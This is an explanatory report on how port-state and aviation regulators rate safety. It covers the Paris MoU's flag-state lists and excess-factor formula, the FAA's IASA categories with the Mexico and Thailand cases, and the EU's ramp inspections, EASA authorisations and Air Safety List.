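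The members then calculate an "excess factor" to show how far a flag is from the limits. For a black flag, they raise the yardstick until the new black limit equals the flag's actual number of detentions. The factor starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every three percentage points added. Comoros has a factor of 4.99 because the yardstick would have to rise by 3.99 steps of three points, to about 19%, for the black limit to equal its 59 detentions. For white flags, they lower the yardstick in the same way, which gives a negative factor. A grey flag's factor runs from 0 at the white limit to 1 at the black limit.

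*Commission Regulation (EU) No 801/2010* (2010) made this method part of EU law. It also divides the black list into four bands: medium risk for a factor above 1, medium to high above 2, high above 3 and very high above 4.

The table below applies the formula to six flags from the current Paris MoU lists.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | White limit | Black limit | Excess factor | List |
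|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 368.9 | 433.4 | −0.19 | White |
| Canada | 35 | 0 | 0% | −0.5 | 5.4 | 0.09 | White |
| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | −0.2 | 6.5 | 0.18 | Grey |
| Tunisia | 31 | 5 | 16.1% | −0.7 | 5.0 | 1.00 | Grey |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | 17.4 | 34.6 | 1.59 | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 10.6 | 25.0 | 4.99 | Black |

### A lenient yardstick

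White flags have detention rates significantly below the 7% yardstick, though the explanatory note describes them as "significantly better than average". The average rate for 2023 to 2025 was about 4%. Panama, a white flag, had a rate nearly one and a half times that, and two other white flags, Antigua and Barbuda (5.4%) and Liberia (4.4%), were also above average. If the yardstick were 4%, the same formula would put Panama and Antigua and Barbuda on the black list and Liberia on the grey list.

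The yardstick has been 7% since at least 2009. The advantage of such a lenient yardstick is that a flag reaches the black list only on strong evidence. But being on the white list shows little more than that a flag is not one of the worst. White-listed flags accounted for about 91% of all inspections and more than 70% of detentions.

### Small flags

India is rated grey and Panama white, even though India's detention rate was well below Panama's. For flags with fewer than 50 inspections, the formula gives a negative white limit. Since a flag cannot have fewer than zero detentions, every such flag would be grey or black under the formula alone.

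Canada, with 35 inspections, and Poland, with 43, are nevertheless white. Both have positive excess factors, which the formula gives only to grey and black flags, so the members must have made an exception for them. The explanatory note does not mention one, but the lists suggest that it covers flags with no detentions. Neither country had a detention, and no flag without one appears on the current or previous grey list. India had one detention in 45 inspections and so did not benefit.

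A flag with one detention needs about 73 inspections to be on the white list. Saudi Arabia had one detention in 72 inspections from 2022 to 2024, which put it on the grey list (Paris MoU, 2025). One more inspection without a detention would have moved it to the white list.

A flag with a poor record can also stay off the black list if it has few inspections. Tunisia had a higher detention rate than six of the ten black-listed flags, but it stayed just inside the grey list because it had only 31 inspections. The grey list therefore includes both mediocre flags and flags with too few inspections to judge.

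For the same reason, the excess factor is a poor guide to which flag is best. The Cayman Islands, Spain and Jersey all had no detentions, but their factors are −1.95, −1.00 and −0.22 because they had different numbers of inspections (299, 88 and 54).

### Inspections are not a random sample

The formula treats a flag's inspections as if inspectors had chosen its ships at random, but targeting affects a flag's detention rate just as it affects a region's. Suppose a flag has 100 ships, 10 of them neglected, and over three years inspectors board each neglected ship six times and each of the others once. If they detain the neglected ships in 20% of inspections and the others in 1%, the flag's detention rate is 8.6%. If they had inspected every ship once, the rate would have been 2.9%.

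The formula also overstates the certainty of such results. It gives six inspections of one rusty ship the same weight as one inspection each of six ships, although repeat inspections of one ship provide less evidence about the registry.

A flag's rating can also affect its later results. Ships under a black-listed flag can face more thorough inspections, which find more faults, so a registry that has started to improve may have trouble getting off the list. But owners who expect frequent inspections may also maintain their ships better.

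Results also depend on which of a flag's ships visit a region. Sierra Leone had 10 detentions in 172 inspections in the Paris region (5.8%) and is on the grey list there. In the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* for the same years, it had 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections (13.6%) and is on the low performance list, the equivalent of the black list. Tokyo's limits match a yardstick of 7%, so the formula does not explain the difference. Sierra Leone may send worse ships to Asia, or inspectors there may be stricter or choose ships differently.

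### What a rating changes

Ships' risk profiles have been based partly on the current lists since 1 July 2026 (Paris MoU, 2026). Only ships with white-listed flags can be rated low risk, so a well-run ship whose flag moves from the grey list to the white list may go much longer between routine inspections. If a flag falls to the black list, its ships that were already close to the high-risk threshold may be inspected much more often.

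Ships also cannot qualify as low risk if their flag has too few inspections to be listed. Kuwait's ships are excluded for this reason, although they had no detentions in 26 inspections and Kuwait has had the required IMO audit.

Panama was grey on the previous lists because it had 390 detentions, 13 more than the white limit of 377. It is now white, even though its detention rate rose slightly, from 5.2% in 2024 to 5.4% in 2025. The count no longer includes 2022, when the difference between the two sets of totals implies that Panama had about 155 detentions, a rate of nearly 8%. The Paris lists do not count detentions elsewhere, including those of Panamanian ships in China in 2026.

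Registries care about their ratings. Ship Management International's *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List* reported that the country's registry had achieved its best performance to date. PortNews' *Greek flag clinches triple quality status across Paris, Tokyo and US regimes* (2026) reported that Greece ranked 25th on the white list. The members encourage this competition. When Panama moved from the grey list to the white list for the first time, the Paris MoU publicly congratulated it and held it up as an example to other flags.

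A registry that wants a better rating can supervise its ships more closely, or it can refuse old ships and remove those with repeated detentions. Removing a ship improves the registry's figures even if nobody repairs the ship, and the owner may register it under a less demanding flag.

It is harder to tell how much the lists matter to charterers and insurers. BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese business website, says a ship's flag affects its financing conditions and chartering prospects, among other things. Charterers have good reason to care because a detention delays their cargo, and insurers may worry that neglect will lead to claims. But there is little public evidence that either group relies on the lists. Both can look up a ship's own inspection record, which is a better guide to its condition than the average for its flag.

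The *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026), from the International Chamber of Shipping, a trade association for shipowners, offers a broader comparison. It warns that a flag may be missing from a region's white list only because its ships do not call there. One missing indicator is therefore not a reliable measure, but if many are missing, companies should question the flag state further.

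### Scores for recognised organisations

The members apply the same formula to recognised organisations. They count only detentions with a serious fault for which the organisation was responsible, set p at 2%, and list organisations with at least 60 inspections in three years. An inspection can count for several organisations if each issued some of the ship's certificates.

The 2% yardstick for recognised organisations is even more lenient than the one for flags. In 2025 the average rate of detentions attributable to these organisations was 0.43%, so the yardstick is nearly five times the average. DNV, a large Norwegian classification society, had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections and would have kept its high rating with 300. The Phoenix Register of Shipping had 8 in 700 inspections, nearly three times the average rate, and still has a medium rating.

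The three entries with a low rating are the Bulgarian Register of Shipping, the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping, and a catch-all category called "Other", which had 35 detentions in 342 inspections. Organisations without detentions seem to get the same exception as flags. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping had too few inspections for a high rating under the formula, but it had no detentions and is rated high.

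### The method due in July 2027

Marine Link reported that the members plan to replace both calculations on 6 July 2027, when the revised EU rules take effect. For recognised organisations, the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes a simpler test based on the overall average detention rate. An organisation will be rated high if its detention rate is below the average, low if it is at least twice the average, and medium otherwise.

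The way inspectors assign blame is changing too. Under the old method, an inspector decides whether the organisation was responsible for each serious fault. Since 1 January 2026, inspectors have also had to link each fault to the relevant certificate. The new method will count the fault against whichever organisation issued or endorsed that certificate. This leaves less to the inspector's judgement, but an organisation may be marked down for damage that happened after its survey. The first ratings will use data from 2026 alone, and a full three years of data will be available from July 2029.

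All recognised organisations will get a rating, however few inspections they have, and a single detention will not immediately give a small organisation a low rating. The members will list organisations alphabetically instead of ranking them, because the ratings are meant only to help choose which ships to inspect.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) replaces the white, grey and black lists of flag states with high, medium and low performance lists. Members of the Paris MoU had adopted the new lists as an alternative in 2019. The directive leaves the exact criteria to the European Commission and requires fair treatment of flag states with small fleets. The Paris MoU describes its method for recognised organisations as consistent with its method for flags, so the two may well use the same thresholds.

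If they are, the largest registries will be among those worse off. Based on figures for 2023 to 2025, flags with a detention rate below about 4% would be rated high and those at about 8% or more would be rated low. Panama and Liberia, which together accounted for almost a quarter of inspections, would both be rated medium, and their ships could no longer qualify as low risk. India, Lithuania and Morocco would rise from grey to high. All ten black flags would be rated low, and so would five grey ones, including Tunisia, unless a special rule for small fleets protected them.

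Measuring flags against the average would remove the gap between the benchmark and actual performance. But a flag could then lose its high rating just because others had improved, and ratings for flags close to the average would depend heavily on luck. South Korea, with 9 detentions in 219 inspections, would be rated medium, but one fewer detention would make its rating high.

The directive also means that every flag on the low list will add two points to a ship's risk score. Currently, the four black flags in the medium-risk band add only one. A ship will qualify as low risk only if its flag is on the high list and its flag state has ratified all the IMO and International Labour Organization conventions that the directive covers. This could exclude some careful flag states. The International Chamber of Shipping points out that a country may apply a convention's main requirements even though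 its domestic law prevents it from ratifying.

Ships of the best-rated flags will also lose their exemption from a first ban for repeated detentions. Ships of high- and medium-rated flags will be banned after a third detention within 24 months, and ships of low-rated flags after a third within 36 months. An owner whose ship has been detained twice will no longer be able to avoid a ban simply by moving it to a highly rated flag, although moving it from a low-rated flag could still shorten the period by a year.

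EU member states on the low list, or on the medium list for two years in a row, should report to the European Commission within four months on their performance as flag states, according to a legislative summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU lawmaking.

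## How the United States rates foreign aviation authorities

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, rates countries by examining the authorities that supervise their airlines, whereas the Paris lists grade flag states by what inspectors find on their ships. Under the FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme, a country is rated Category 1 if its authority's oversight meets the standards of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, and Category 2 if it does not. The rating determines whether the country's airlines may start or expand flights to the United States with their own aircraft.

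### From application to rating

An assessment usually begins when a foreign airline asks the US Department of Transportation for permission to fly to the United States or to code-share with a US airline. In a code-share, the US airline sells seats on the foreign airline's flights under its own code. Before deciding, the department asks the FAA whether the airline's home authority can certify and supervise international airlines. In autumn 2026 an FAA team spent five days in Kazakhstan on such an assessment. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) described the audit as a key step towards US flights by the Kazakh airline Air Astana.

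The FAA can also reassess a rated country at any time if it has reason to believe the country no longer meets the standards.

A visit typically lasts a week. The team has a leader, specialists in flight operations and maintenance, and an aviation lawyer. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the team goes through a standard checklist with local officials, looks at a sample of records and follows up on any failings. It usually also visits an airline or two, but only to see how the authority deals with them. The FAA may also skip the visit and rely on other sources of information.

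Back in the United States, the team writes a detailed report. If the team has found failings, the FAA invites the authority to final discussions, where the two sides review each finding and what the authority has done about it since the visit. They mark each finding as open or closed, and both sign the record. The FAA then assigns the country a category, informs its government and publishes the category. If the country is in Category 1 and an airline's application is pending, the Transportation Department grants the permission and the FAA issues the airline's operating conditions.

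The full assessment can take much longer than the visit. EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) reports that in India's previous assessment, the FAA audited the Indian authority in October 2021, held consultations in April 2022, carried out further reviews that July and September, and confirmed the Category 1 rating in April 2023.

The programme's legal basis is the proviso in Article 33 of the Chicago Convention and US air transport agreements with other governments. The US model agreement lets either side ask for consultations about the other's safety oversight. If one side does not correct a problem within a reasonable time, the other may restrict or suspend the permissions of that side's airlines. It can do this without consultations if the danger is urgent, as the FAA explains in its overview of the programme.

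### The eight critical elements

The checklist groups ICAO's standards on crew licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness under eight "critical elements" of safety oversight, which ICAO itself defined.

| Critical element | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| Primary aviation legislation | A law that gives the authority power to regulate and inspect airlines |
| Specific operating regulations | Detailed rules that put ICAO's standards into effect |
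| State system and oversight functions | An authority with a clear structure, enough money and enough staff |
| Technical personnel | Inspectors with suitable qualifications and up-to-date training |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | Manuals and equipment that inspectors need to do the job |
| Licensing and certification | Proper checks before the authority approves an airline, aircraft or pilot |
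| Surveillance | Continued inspection after approval |
| Resolution of safety concerns | Follow-up to make sure that airlines correct the faults |

A country has to meet the standards for all eight elements to get Category 1, and failing any one puts it in Category 2. This strictness makes sense because the elements depend on one another. But with only two ratings, a country with one serious gap gets the same rating as a country with hardly any oversight.

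### What Category 2 forbids

For an airline that already flies to the United States, a Category 2 rating is closer to a freeze than to the flight ban people often take it for. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* and policy statements set out the restrictions, which depend on what the airline was doing at the time of the assessment.

| Activity | Under a Category 2 rating |
|---|---|
| US services that the country's airlines already operate | May continue at current levels under closer FAA checks, but airlines may not expand or change them |
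| New US services by an airline that does not yet fly there | Not allowed with the airline's own aircraft and crews |
| New US services with aircraft and crew hired from an approved airline | Allowed |
| A US airline's code on flights by the country's airlines | Not allowed |
| US airlines' own flights to the country | Not affected |
| The country's domestic flights and flights to third countries | Not covered, unless they carry a US airline's code |

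The FAA's documents are not entirely consistent on code-sharing. Its overview implies that existing code-shares may continue at their previous level, but when the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, US airlines had to take their codes off flights operated by Mexican airlines. Mexican airlines could still put their codes on flights operated by US airlines, because the FAA supervises those flights.

The freeze is an odd compromise from a safety point of view. An airline whose national regulator the FAA has just found inadequate can keep flying passengers to New York, while a newer airline from the same country, perhaps with better aircraft, cannot start. The compromise avoids stranding passengers and reduces the diplomatic shock of a downgrade, and FAA inspectors can check the aircraft more often when they land. But the freeze also gives an airline that expects a downgrade a reason to add flights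 beforehand.

The third row of the table refers to wet leasing, in which an airline hires an aircraft with its crew, and usually maintenance and insurance as well. The supplier must be a properly supervised US airline, or an airline from a Category 1 country that already has permission to serve the United States with its own aircraft. Passengers' safety then depends on the supplier's regulator, so the weakness of the hiring airline's home authority matters much less. Wet leasing is an expensive way for an airline to keep a route, because it pays for another company's aircraft and pilots while its own may sit idle.

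### Changes since 1992

The FAA first tried assessing foreign aviation authorities by visiting 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States, according to its order *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016). It formally set up the programme in 1992 and began publishing the results in 1994, using three categories: acceptable, conditional and unacceptable. In 2000 it merged the unacceptable category into the conditional one and began using an asterisk to mark countries that had no airlines serving the United States.

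By 2013 some ratings were badly out of date, because countries stayed on the list long after their airlines had stopped flying to the United States and their officials had stopped dealing with the FAA. The FAA decided to remove a country after four years without US flights, code-shares or significant contact with the FAA. A country removed from the list needs a full new assessment before its airlines can serve the United States with their own aircraft.

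The FAA announced larger changes in the Federal Register in September 2022. It cut the period before removal from four years to two, because it had found its information unreliable after two years without regular contact. It promised to warn governments informally before starting a reassessment, and to give any country it downgraded a plan for correcting its failings. More controversially, it said it would freeze a Category 1 country's US flights and code-shares as soon as it notified the country of a reassessment. The country's airlines would have faced much of the Category 2 penalty before the FAA finished the reassessment, but the government would have had less to gain from stalling.

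That policy is no longer in force, although some descriptions of the programme still treat it as current. The FAA suspended it on 16 August 2024, after receiving questions about the changes, and said the 2013 policy remained active. On the same day, it asked for public comment on a set of proposals, including one to drop the asterisk.

### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

Between October 2020 and February 2021, the FAA reassessed Mexico's Federal Civil Aviation Agency and found that it did not meet ICAO's standards in several areas. On 20 May 2021, Mexico published reforms to its Civil Aviation Law, which the audit had found to be out of line with international requirements on matters such as permits and licences (Landa Thierry and González, 2021, *Mexico Updates Civil Aviation Law After U.S. Audit*). The FAA still moved Mexico to Category 2 five days later.

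After the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add any, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Delta also had to take its code off flights operated by its partner Aeromexico, Mexico's largest full-service airline. Delta told AIN that it could still add as many flights to Mexico as it liked (*FAA Downgrades Mexico's Safety Rating to Category 2*, 2021). The downgrade therefore gave US airlines an advantage over Mexican ones on the same routes, though Delta lost some of the benefit of its partnership.

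The FAA did not publish a list of the elements that Mexico had failed, but Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety* reported what Mexican officials said after a follow-up review in 2022. According to the transport ministry, Mexico had fixed the problems identified in 2021, but the FAA's specialists were still concerned about legislation, the Mexican aviation agency's budget, the hiring of suitable staff and some of the agency's inspection systems. These concerns seem to match at least four of the eight elements: legislation, the oversight system, technical personnel and surveillance.

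Mexico amended its aviation laws again in May 2023. The FAA sent teams of experts several times over two years under technical assistance agreements and restored the Category 1 rating in September 2023, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*. The freeze had lasted nearly 28 months.

The improvement may not have lasted. FAA inspectors returned in August 2026 and checked 339 items. In October they sent Mexico 21 findings, mostly about outdated rules and manuals and the need for more training, inspection and staff, according to Quadratín México's *La aviación mexicana recibe informe de la FAA con 21 observaciones* (2026). Mexico therefore satisfied the inspectors on about 94% of the items but could still lose its rating.

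Tania Carro, a deputy transport minister, said the findings were the same as last time. El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026) traced the shortages of money, inspectors and training back through three FAA audits over 15 years. The first led to an earlier downgrade in 2010, which lasted four months. Governments can be tempted to find money and staff when a downgrade threatens, then let the budget shrink again once the rating is safe. Conditions could still have improved between audits, because two audits can both find a shortage of inspectors even if the second shortage is much smaller.

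Mexico has again made promises in response to the threat of another downgrade. *FAA-Herabstufung*, an article on the German aviation site airliners.de, reported that Mexico was giving its aviation agency more money and 100 more employees. But Montañez Romero (2026), in *Desaira México alertas aéreas*, reported that the finance ministry was holding back part of a budget of up to 1.4 billion pesos until the agency hired the specialists. FAA auditors are due back from 16 to 18 December 2026, and Mexico expects the result in February 2027.

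### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand took far longer to recover its rating. In early 2015, ICAO auditors found a "significant safety concern" about how the country certified its airlines, and ICAO made the finding public that June. The FAA downgraded Thailand on 1 December 2015. Its announcement did not name the elements that Thailand had failed, but ICAO's finding suggests that certification was one of the main weaknesses.

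The downgrade did not cancel any flights by Thai Airways, the national carrier, which had ended its last US service, to Los Angeles, in October 2015. But because the airline had no existing flights to keep, it fell under the stricter rule and could not return with its own aircraft. An airline that leaves the US market before a downgrade can therefore lose more access than one that stays.

The Thai government had already replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, in October 2015. The new regulator then re-examined the certificates of the country's international airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Thailand hoped to regain Category 1 by 2018. The FAA did not restore it until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

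Part of the reason may be that Thailand had less to lose than Mexico. Mexican airlines had a large US business and a powerful American partner, whereas no Thai airline was flying to the United States at the time of the downgrade. Thai Airways was also in financial trouble for several of those years and began a court-supervised restructuring in 2020. Tourists could still reach Thailand on other countries' airlines, and more than 35 million foreigners visited in 2024. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a freeze on growth is unlikely to put much pressure on a government whose airlines have no immediate plans to grow.

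### The countries now in Category 2

The FAA's list of 18 April 2025 puts four authorities in Category 2:

- Bangladesh
- Russia
- Venezuela
- the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates aviation for Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines

No later list had replaced it by mid-November 2026, when the FAA's results page was still dated 23 April 2025, as EconoTimes noted. More changes may follow soon. Besides Mexico and Kazakhstan, the FAA was reportedly due to review India from 16 to 20 November. India lost its rating in January 2014 and regained it in 2015.

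Of the 84 entries on the list, 80 (about 95%) are in Category 1, compared with a third of the authorities that the FAA first assessed. In 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA cited as broad evidence that the programme works.

The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's success, because countries that fail tend to drop off the list. A Category 2 country with no US service cannot start one with its own aircraft, so it may well go four years with no flights, no code-shares and little contact with the FAA, which then removes it from the list. Its airlines still cannot serve the US until a new assessment, but the country no longer counts as a failure. Oversight has probably improved a lot, though by less than the change from one-third to 95% suggests.

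### Good airlines with weak regulators

The most common complaint about the programme is that it punishes airlines for their regulators' failings. When Mexico lost its rating, Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said, "This is not about Aeromexico." Delta saw no safety deficiency at its partner Aeromexico and blamed the Mexican regulator's procedures.

The FAA argues for judging the regulator because an airline's certificate is only as reliable as the authority that issued it. An airline may be well run today, but if its finances deteriorate and it starts to skimp on maintenance, a weak regulator may not notice. The FAA cannot do this monitoring itself because it sees the foreign airline's aircraft mainly when they land in the United States.

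This is a convincing reason to rate regulators, but a less convincing reason to ignore other evidence. The FAA notes that foreign airlines carrying a US airline's code already undergo regular safety audits under a separate federal programme. An airline that passes these audits still loses the code if its country falls to Category 2, even though the audits provide direct evidence about the airline. The European Union, by contrast, can exempt individual airlines when it bans the rest of a country's carriers.

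One advantage of the country-wide penalty is that it gives well-run airlines a reason to lobby for a better regulator. These airlines are often better placed than foreign officials to persuade their own government to pay for inspectors.

### Overlap with ICAO's audits

ICAO also audits its members' safety oversight, using the same eight elements. Its mandatory audits began in 1999, several years after the American programme started. A government may reasonably question the need for two assessments, particularly if the same few officials have to prepare for both.

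The FAA makes some use of ICAO's results. Under the 2013 policy, it can use reliable outside information to supplement or replace its own visit. In its 2022 statement, it listed negative ICAO findings among the factors it uses to decide which countries to reassess, but it considered ICAO information more than two years old to be of limited value.

The two assessments also serve different purposes. ICAO's audits produce scores, findings and sometimes a public warning, and other governments decide how to respond. The FAA has to decide whether an airline may expand its flights. Thailand regained its American rating seven and a half years after it had resolved ICAO's most serious concern. Either the FAA was looking at problems that ICAO's warning did not cover, or it was slow to recognise the improvement. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the FAA publishes the rating but not the full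 report.

### Room for politics

The same secrecy makes it harder to answer the charge that politics can affect the ratings. The United States writes the report, decides the result and imposes the penalty, and its own airlines may gain from a foreign competitor's downgrade. The FAA also has some discretion over which countries to reassess. The factors it listed in 2022 included inquiries from Congress and the Transportation Department's "administrative emphasis items and initiatives", neither of which is necessarily about safety.

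The FAA defends its ratings mainly by pointing to its procedures. It uses ICAO's standards instead of American ones, applies the same published checklist to every country, and lets each government respond to the findings before assigning a rating. It also said the early freeze in its 2022 policy was partly meant to protect against outside pressure to delay action. These safeguards make it difficult to invent a failing but do less to prevent favouritism in timing, since the FAA could reassess a rival promptly and wait another year to reassess an ally.

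Russia's downgrade is the one most easily suspected of being political, because the FAA announced it in April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine. But there were also serious safety grounds. Russia was putting leased foreign aircraft on its own register while sanctions cut off spare parts and technical support. The downgrade had little immediate effect because, as Airport Technology reported, no airline was then operating scheduled flights between the two countries, and the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft by a separate order.

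## How the European Union bans and authorises foreign airlines

The European Union checks foreign aircraft, the airlines that fly them and the authorities that oversee those airlines. National inspectors examine aircraft on the ground between flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) authorises each foreign commercial operator that it finds safe enough to fly to the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps the Air Safety List of airlines that it has banned or restricted. Poor inspection results can lead EASA to withdraw an airline's authorisation or the Commission to add the airline to the list. EASA must revoke the authorisation of any airline that the Commission bans.

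### Ramp inspections

Fifty countries took part in the inspection programme in January 2020, including Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to EASA's *EU Ramp Inspection Programme*. Inspectors hold non-EU airlines to ICAO's standards. EU countries also inspect one another's airlines against EU rules, which are often stricter.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012) requires national authorities to inspect any aircraft they suspect of breaking the rules. They plan their other inspections according to traffic and risk. At least every four months, EASA sends them a priority list, which includes airlines with worrying results, airlines flying to the EU for the first time, and airlines that the Commission has restricted but not fully banned.

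EASA also sets a yearly target number of inspections for each airline that lands often in several participating countries. According to EASA's *Ramp Inspection Manual* (2022), the target depends on the airline's traffic and EASA's confidence in the airline and its home authority. EASA divides the target among the countries, which should not exceed their share without a safety reason. This keeps several countries from repeatedly inspecting the same reliable airline. Inspectors can depart from the plan if, for example, a whistle-blower contacts them or air traffic controllers report that a flight ran short of fuel.

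Countries outside this coordinated scheme have a simpler guideline. Each year they should carry out at least one inspection for every foreign airline that landed there 50 times or more, one for every five airlines that landed less often, and one for every 2,000 landings. A country with 40 regular foreign airlines, 50 occasional ones and 60,000 landings should carry out at least 80 inspections, or one for every 750 landings.

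Inspectors have to work quickly because they must try not to delay the flight unreasonably. They grade each fault by its effect on safety.

| Category | Effect on safety | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | The inspector tells the captain |
| 2 | Significant | The inspecting authority also informs the airline and its home authority, and asks the airline for evidence of corrective action |
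| 3 | Major | The authority also acts at once, by restricting the flight, requiring a correction before departure, grounding the aircraft or banning the airline from the country |

Under EASA's manual, inspectors can ground an aircraft only if its crew or airline refuses an inspection, seriously hinders it, refuses to correct a major fault or ignores a restriction. This is narrower than the rule for ships, which can be detained for the fault itself. If inspectors find badly secured cargo on an aircraft, the crew can tie it down and leave. If they find a faulty oxygen system, they may let the aircraft fly at a lower altitude.

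EASA's *2025 output of the EU RAMP Inspection Programme* (2026) reports 10,683 inspections of 6,804 aircraft. About half the inspections were of commercial aeroplanes from non-EU airlines, and these produced 1,152 category 3 findings, roughly one for every five inspections. Across the programme, common category 3 findings included loose cabin equipment (161 cases), skipped or incorrect maintenance (146) and badly secured cargo (123).

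Non-EU airlines did only slightly worse than EU airlines on the five items that produced the most findings, with about 0.51 findings per inspection compared with 0.46. Inspectors apply different standards to the two groups and do not choose aircraft at random, so this small gap does not show that the groups are almost equally safe. Inspectors also learn little from a ramp inspection about how well an airline trains its pilots.

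The inspection reports are confidential, whereas the Paris MoU authorities publish the names of ships they detain. Participating authorities can read all the reports, and each airline can see its own. The press occasionally reports a result. The Free Press Journal's *Air India faces 1.96 safety finding ratio in Europe* reported that Air India's ratio fell to 1.76 after further inspections and corrective steps. A fault still counts towards an airline's ratio after it is corrected, but the airline can ask the inspecting authority to delete a finding made in error.

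### EASA's authorisation

A non-EU airline needs EASA's safety authorisation before it can carry passengers or cargo commercially to, from or within the EU. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 452/2014* introduced this requirement and moved the safety assessment of foreign airlines from the member states to EASA. Member states still decide which foreign airlines may serve their airports commercially, but EASA notes that they cannot issue an operating permit until the airline has its safety authorisation. Humanitarian and air ambulance flights can start without this authorisation if the operator notifies EASA and is not banned.

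The airline applies to EASA at least 30 days before its first flight, sending its operating certificate from the home authority and details of its planned flights. Once EASA has all the documents, it has 30 days for an initial assessment, or longer if it needs further checks or an audit. It can approve an airline without visiting it because it considers ramp inspection reports, accident records, penalties imposed by other countries, and audits of the home authority, such as ICAO's.

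To get the authorisation, an airline needs a good record, and EASA must have no evidence of major deficiencies in the home authority's ability to certify and oversee that airline.

The authorisation has no expiry date, but EASA reviews each airline at least every two years, or every four if the airline and its authority have given no cause for concern. If EASA makes a "level 2" finding, meaning a breach that could lower safety, the airline must identify the root cause and correct the problem by an agreed deadline. If the airline misses the deadline, EASA raises the finding to level 1 and must limit or suspend the authorisation. Falsifying documents or refusing EASA access to the airline's premises is a level 1 finding from the start.

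EASA must also limit or suspend the authorisation if it has verifiable evidence that the home authority cannot oversee the airline, even if the airline has done nothing wrong. If no one has fixed the problem within 12 months of a suspension, EASA may revoke the authorisation. It may then wait nine months before considering a new application.

The European Commission (2018) announced a system to warn air traffic controllers in every member state about unsafe aircraft, so that enforcement does not depend on an inspector being at the right airport. Refusing an airline authorisation can also lead to a ban. In December 2024, the Commission put Air Tanzania on the Air Safety List because of concerns that had also led EASA to refuse it an authorisation, according to AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU* (2024).

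### How the Commission decides on a ban

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) combined the member states' national bans into a common list. Every member state must enforce the list, so an airline banned from one cannot fly to a neighbouring one instead.

The Commission can propose a ban on its own initiative or at a member state's request, and must consider at least every three months whether the list needs updating. In an emergency, a member state can ban an airline from its own territory, but must then ask the Commission to update the list. Britain imposed such a ban on Mahan Air of Iran on 20 July 2007. That September, the European Commission (2007) cited the ban as evidence against the airline, along with repeated faults that British and German inspectors had found on its aircraft.

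The Commission considers three broad criteria:

- verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at the airline, from sources such as ramp inspections, accidents, EASA's assessments or another country's ban
- the airline's inability or unwillingness to correct them
- the home authority's inability or unwillingness to enforce the standards

The Commission judges each case on its merits, without a score or threshold like the ones for flag states. It can ban one airline or every airline that a country certifies. Case-by-case judgment lets the Commission act on a serious warning before there are enough inspections for a statistical test, but it also makes decisions harder to predict and charges of favouritism harder to disprove.

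An airline can defend itself before the Commission decides whether to ban it. When the Commission drew up the first list, airlines could read the member states' documents, reply in writing and present their case in person within 10 working days (European Commission, 2006). They could also address the Air Safety Committee, a group of member state experts chaired by the Commission. Airlines can still be banned after a hearing. In March 2009 the committee heard Starline KZ of Kazakhstan, but the Commission banned the airline because it found too little evidence that Starline had fixed its problems. In 2020 the Commission banned all Armenian airlines after hearings with their authority and six of the airlines (European Commission, *Aviation Safety*, 2020).

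The committee then votes on the Commission's draft. The Commission cannot adopt it if a qualified majority (at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population) votes against it. The experts often agree. Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the committee's recommendation in May 2026 was unanimous. If an airline clearly poses a serious risk and member states' urgent measures have not resolved it, the Commission can impose a provisional ban and take the matter to the committee within 10 working days.

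### The list of June 2026

The latest update, the 48th, came out in June 2026. It bans 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026).

| Group | Airlines |
|---|---|
| Banned because of weak oversight in 16 countries | 126 |
| Certified in Russia and banned | 22 |
| Banned individually | 6 |
| **Total banned** | **154** |
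| Restricted to certain aircraft types | 2 |

The six airlines banned individually are Iraqi Airways, Fly Baghdad, Iran Aseman Airlines, Air Zimbabwe, Air Express Algeria and Venezuela's Avior Airlines. The two restricted airlines are Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo. A full ban also prevents an airline from flying over the EU.

More than four-fifths of the banned airlines are therefore on the list because of their home authorities. The EU can judge airlines one by one, but most of its bans resemble a country rating. These bans are stricter than the American Category 2 rating, which lets existing flights continue.

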